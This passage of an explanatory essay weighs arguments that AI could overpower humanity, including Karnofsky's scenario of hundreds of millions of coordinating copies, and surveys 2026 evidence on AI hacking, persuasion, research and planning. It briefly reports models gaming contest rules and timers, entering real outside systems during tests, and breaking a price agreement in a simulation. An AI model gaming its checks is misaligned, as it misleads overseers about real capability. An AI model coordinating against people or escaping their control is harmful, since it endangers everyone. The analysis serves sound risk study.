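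That conclusion depends on probabilities that Sotos assumes rather than measures. He also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance per year of ending civilization, which he equates with about 50,000 such people. He says that so many dangerous people would be a nearer and more likely threat. But by his formula, adding this machine to the 3,000 people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Superintelligence is unimportant only if it is about as restrained as a person, or if a great many people can already do the same damage.

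His main point doesn't depend on the formula, though. Even if a critic proved that superintelligence will never exist, a malicious person with a good enough savant system would be just as dangerous.

### Millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts Bostrom's argument about cognitive superpowers but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that machines no more capable than people could win by outnumbering them.

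He imagines the first AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could use the same computers to run many copies afterward. If training took *T* operations and each copy needed *r* operations per second, the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year would be

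$$\frac{T}{r \times 31{,}500{,}000}$$

where the last figure is roughly the number of seconds in a year. For example, 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy would give about 317 million copies. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

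This argument doesn't require any copy to surpass a person, but each copy must still match a person at all remote intellectual work. That is much more than a savant system can do, so a critic who expects lasting gaps in AI's abilities can still object. The number of copies also depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, the same total computing power would support about 3 million copies, which is more like a large company than a rival civilization.

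Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would coordinate against people, and leaves for later why they would. He points out that they could act without bodies by recruiting human allies or operating robots remotely. People could switch off servers, but he expects a large enough group of AIs to find somewhere safe to run, for instance on property a human ally had bought for them.

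### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies already apply a version of the threshold condition. Under their safety frameworks, they choose precautions based on a model's specific capabilities rather than on whether it is smarter than a person. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High in any one category needs safeguards before release, however weak it is in the other two.

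Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties capability thresholds to sets of precautions called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In an interview quoted in *The Problem*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that ASL-4 could arrive between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic first applied ASL-3, the level below, in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make weapons of mass destruction.

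These thresholds are much lower than Bostrom's. They are based on how much a model could add to what a person can already do, which is closer to Sotos's concern than to the worry about a machine that outmatches civilization. Crossing one is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't prove that a disaster would follow without them.

The companies don't fully agree on which abilities belong on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework a few months later. Separate thresholds for each ability can also miss dangerous combinations. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for hacking and persuasion, yet still break into a company's systems by persuading an employee to reveal a password and then exploiting a minor flaw.

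### Whether strategy brings generality back

Some of the abilities on Bostrom's list may be impossible to have in isolation. A good military or political strategist has to understand people, technology, money and much else. Bostrom thinks that building a machine with any one of the six superpowers may be as hard as building a fully general AI. He writes that even a specialized engineering AI might need to interpret its users' requests, foresee how a design would behave in the real world and work out how to obtain materials.

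Benthall gives another reason to expect overlap, arguing that hacking and social manipulation both depend partly on prediction, since hackers must predict computer networks and manipulators must predict people. The limits he sees on improving prediction would therefore slow progress in both, making a takeover less likely but not impossible.

If strategy needs broad competence, a dangerous machine would be harder to build than the threshold condition suggests, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold would pose no such threat on their own. But broad competence is much less than dominance. A machine that planned brilliantly might need to understand people only about as well as an average diplomat, and it might not need to appreciate music at all. The threshold condition would then set lower thresholds for the supporting abilities.

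Critics who insist that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities also have trouble making this objection. When they argue that strategizing well requires being good at nearly everything, they make strategy look more like the general intelligence they deny. If the abilities really are separate, nothing prevents developers from building the dangerous ones first.

### Attacking a weak dimension

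People might defeat a machine by exploiting whatever it does badly. Suppose a plan to seize power has ten steps, each relying on a different ability. If the machine succeeds at nine of them 99 percent of the time and at the tenth 20 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 18 percent of the time. Perfecting the nine strong abilities would raise this only to 20 percent.

Russell writes that people can't switch off a superintelligence, just as they can't beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another very strong Go program. He used a tactic that a second program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. It involved slowly surrounding a group of stones, a danger that human players would have noticed.

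So a machine can be far ahead of people overall, even within one game, and still have a weakness that lets them win. But people probably could not count on finding such a weakness in time. KataGo could not refuse to play Pelrine, change the rules or ask for help, whereas a strategically aware machine might avoid contests it was likely to lose, or pay someone to handle the step it was bad at. To do this, it would first have to identify its own weaknesses, which KataGo did not do.

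Karnofsky's scenario is especially vulnerable to this objection. Hundreds of millions of copies of one model would share its blind spots, so a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest until they learned to avoid it.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful through technology and institutions, with little change in their brains. An AI's capability likewise gives it power only if it gains access to money, machines or other means of acting on the world. They think society should focus on preventing capable systems from acquiring power.

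Much of what Carlsmith and Sotos say supports them. An isolated computer can do nothing, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* notes that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". To make its own chips, for example, a machine would need a factory costing billions of dollars, which would be hard to hide. A machine that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform large organizations with the best technology, including other AI.

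Chollet's observation that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world fits this distinction too. The most powerful human actors are groups such as governments and companies, and a brilliant person working alone seldom beats them. But the comparison is less reassuring about AI, because an AI, unlike a person, could make a million copies of itself and form a company with them.

Several of the abilities on Bostrom's list are also ways of turning capability into power. An AI could hack into a system that nobody meant to connect to it, or persuade someone to connect it. People may also hand over access without being tricked. Karnofsky expects companies to give AI systems a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps control of robots and weapons, for ordinary economic reasons. Limiting what AI systems can access could therefore help keep capability from becoming power, but people would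 have to maintain those limits even when doing so is expensive.

### Defenders with AI

Defenders will have AI too, which changes how much ability is dangerous. If a hacking score of 80 is enough to disable a power grid today, the threshold might rise to 97 once the grid's operators use AI to fix most of its flaws. An attacker that scored 95 would then fail, though it would have succeeded before. Bostrom's standard already includes this effect because it compares a machine with everyone else combined. Carlsmith also expects a world with dangerous systems to have much better defenses than the world of 2021.

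Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how such defenses might work against pandemics in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would normally pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one on average and die out. Buterin adds that widespread genetic sequencing would make it hard for an engineered disease to spread unnoticed.

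The figures are rough guesses, and the factors multiply in full only if the measures don't overlap. They also depend on governments and building owners installing the equipment before an attack. Sotos is less hopeful about biological defense, because microbes can spread widely before anyone develops a countermeasure and a cure, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Even so, he thinks defenses are worth building against a superintelligence as well as against people. The machine would still have to wait for physical materials, however clever its plan, and that would give people time to stop it.

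Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between AI systems would protect people, because the defenders' systems might help the attackers. That would be a serious problem if many systems had similar goals and could coordinate in secret, but this possibility needs a separate argument, since companies and governments will be trying to build systems that defend against one another's attacks. If defenders can trust their AI, whether they or the attackers have the advantage may depend on the ability involved. A software company can use a model to find and fix flaws before it releases a program, but a new vaccine has to go through trials while the disease spreads.

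## How AI systems perform on strategically relevant abilities

By late 2026, AI systems were better than skilled people at persuading strangers in text conversations and at solving many well-defined problems in mathematics and physics. They could also take over simulated company networks that nobody was defending. But they were still worse than skilled people at managing long research projects, and they often went bankrupt when they ran simulated businesses. Nick Bostrom lists all of these abilities among those that bring power.

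The evidence varies in quality. In some experiments, people and AI did the same task. In others, an expert guessed how long a person would need, and a few had no human comparison.

### AI research

Most controlled comparisons with human AI researchers are too old to show much about current models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, describes PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent from early 2025 scored 27 percent on a set of papers where the human baseline was 41 percent. On other research tasks from that period, agents outperformed human experts under short time limits but did worse under longer ones, so people seem to have used the extra time better. The survey found no later results for any of these tests.

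Reviewers in another experiment rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on researchers' ideas. Carrying out an idea can reveal flaws that nobody noticed in the proposal.

The most recent overall judgment is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In September, Anthropic judged the model "well below" its own researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests gave consistent results. Those tests are useful because Anthropic was judging its own product and might prefer not to find abilities that call for expensive precautions.

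*Section 2*, a repost of Anthropic's evaluations from April, includes a survey of 18 of the company's staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. One of its main weaknesses compared with senior researchers was managing its own work over a week.

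AI does much better when a computer can score every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which the company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat the human baseline. Claude Fable set a record in a similar contest with an image classifier, but *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that part of the gain came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade much of the solution. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview similarly moved all the computation to where the timer didn't measure it.

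Such tricks matter for self-improvement. If an AI raises its test scores partly by cheating, a person has to work out which improvements are real before using them to train the next model. People then remain a bottleneck even in research that seems easy to automate.

### Technology research

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished problems, supplied by physicists, with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less. With web search and programming tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without the web, each model still solved 46, apparently because it had memorized much of the research literature.

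In one problem, the model must take a calculation that physicists had done in a five-dimensional spacetime and redo it in four dimensions. A coauthor of the original paper needed about a day to adapt it. Two weaker models copied formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions, but GPT-6 Astra made the necessary changes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its other answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

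No physicists took the test, so the human side of the comparison is an estimate. Each model attempted the full set only once under each condition, and only the final answers counted. More importantly, the test didn't measure the ability to turn a question into a definite calculation, because a physicist had already done that for each one. Chandra and colleagues find that agents lack "taste" in problems, tend to dwell on uninteresting details, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. They acknowledge that these are impressions, not measurements. But the impressions fit the record as of October 2026, when autonomous agents had solved famous problems in mathematics but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where finding the right question is a larger part of the work.

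A mathematical result from September allows a comparison between AI and the best human specialists. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. An open problem is a better test than a benchmark for this comparison, because the answer could not have been in the training data and the best specialists had worked on it.

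The relevant ability on Bostrom's list is designing new technology, including weapons. A correct calculation is only one part of that, and neither result involves building anything. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

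### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

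AISI found that a newer version of the same model soon completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation three times.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that these networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. A real intruder can fail at any step if someone notices, so the results are more relevant to a small company that neglects security than to a bank. The 20 hours are also an estimate of how long experts would need and don't measure how often they would succeed.

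OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have read about the flaws during training, OpenAI built a second version using only flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39 percent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent. The perfect score probably overstates what GPT-6 Astra can do with unfamiliar flaws, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger on the second version.

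Experts working with OpenAI also found that the model, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to attack well-protected web browsers. OpenAI classifies the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety framework. Models also entered real outside systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low rather than very low, citing its uncertainty after such incidents. So these abilities work outside simulations, though nobody has published how often models would succeed against a well-defended target.

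### Persuasion

The best comparison between AI and people is for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI tried to persuade them by providing information, the strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most effective.

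| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Across the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

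The AI won mostly because it was fast. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across people and AI, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

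On an ability profile with separate scores for choosing arguments and typing speed, the AI might match the debaters on the first and far exceed them on the second, which was enough to beat them. A critic can fairly deny that this makes the AI a wiser speaker, but the effect on the listener is the same either way.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

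Much of the effect had worn off among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and they spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention. Some of the Russian operators' claims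 spread far enough for officials to deny them, but those operators had also set up a front research center staffed by real people.

The campaigns don't contradict the experiments, because a comment that people scroll past is very different from a long conversation. The campaigns suggest that reaching an audience was a bigger obstacle than writing persuasively. Anthropic also tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on influence campaigns. It scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

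### Economic productivity

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Developers saved 40 percent more changes to their projects with tools that complete lines of code, 140 percent more once they also had agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent more with agents that work on their own.

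The gains were smaller for finished products. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 percent increase in coding led to 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total app use.

They explain this by bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where a lower number means that one is a poorer replacement for the other. This corresponds to an exponent of *p* = −3 in the family of averages used earlier for thinking and experiments. If AI and human effort count equally and human effort stays fixed, output can rise by at most

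$$2^{1/3} - 1 \approx 26\%$$

however much AI effort grows, compared with 100 percent under the harmonic mean. The limit would no longer apply if AI took over the human part of the work as well, and that part has been shrinking with each generation of tools.

The study compares developers who use AI with developers who don't, so it can't show whether AI alone is more productive than a person. Epoch AI's trial of six models on its staff's work is more direct evidence. None of the models met the standard for an employee, though the trial covers only one organization's tasks.

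A lack of extra downloads doesn't prove that the new software is worthless either, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may take users from another. But for an AI system that needs money to gain power, the number of paying users matters more than the amount of code.

### Planning over long periods

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, three times each. A model starts each run with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, while customers' tastes change and competitors improve. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations, complaints and other records.

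The company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 had the best run, ending with $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in another of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules made $15.8 million.

That program had an unfair advantage, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for its rules and reported the best one. The models still did poorly compared with the most money anyone could make, which is around $2.2 billion by a loose estimate. The length of the task may not be the main problem. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested made a profit, though 50 days may be too short to recover the cost of starting a company.

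In strategy games, models have shown a more specific weakness, often failing to do what they had just planned. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had models play Civilization VI, in which players build and defend an empire, sometimes for more than 300 turns. The models won 3 of 23 games against the game's built-in opponents. Within ten turns, they had carried out only 48 to 66 percent of the specific steps in their written plans, counting a partly finished step as half.

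Some of those changes of plan may have been sensible, but it is harder to defend how little the models watched their rivals. The models' instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check during the last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't use it to rank models.

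No people took part in either test, so neither can show directly that humans plan better. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Its creator, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the top models make only a small fraction of that. In a competitive version with three models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't directly comparable to the $63,000 estimate, because the three models were competing for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

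The models in these tests date from the summer of 2026 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra and later models may do better, particularly since some of the failures came from not checking available information, which seems easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

### The six abilities side by side

| Ability | Best evidence | AI compared with skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Anthropic's judgment of its own model | Below overall, above on some tasks that a computer can score |
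| Technology research | Chandra and colleagues' physics problems and the result on prime numbers | Above on well-defined problems |
| Hacking | AISI's simulated networks | Near, when nobody defends the network |
| Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | Above in text conversations |
| Economic productivity | Epoch AI's trial on its staff's work | Below |
| Planning | Chen and colleagues' simulated company and Vending-Bench 2 | Probably below |

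The best results in the table come from different systems. GPT-6 Astra did best on the physics problems, Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated networks, and Claude Fable 5 in the simulated company. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than those three, was the most persuasive. A single model might by now match the best result in every row, but nobody has given one model all these tests.

Even with a complete set of scores, an average would be a poor guide to danger because it would depend on arbitrary weights. Counting the abilities in which AI leads would also be a poor guide, since a system better than people at planning but worse at persuasion would get the same total as one with those two results reversed. Only the first would have the planning that Joseph Carlsmith's definition requires of a system that could seek power by itself.

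A row marked "above" also shows what AI can do under test conditions, which is different from having power in the world. In these tests, the AI persuaders had a willing audience, the physics problems were ready to solve, and nobody was guarding the networks. Only the software study tracks an ability from the task to the market. The gain shrank from 180 percent in coding to 30 percent in releases, with no measurable gain in use. Gains in other abilities may shrink less. Breaking into a network, for example, doesn't depend on customers, and one success in ten attempts can be enough.

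A row marked "below" does not guarantee safety either, because a person can provide what the model lacks. People planned the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns and used ChatGPT for parts of the work, so the models' weakness at long-term planning did not prevent the campaigns.
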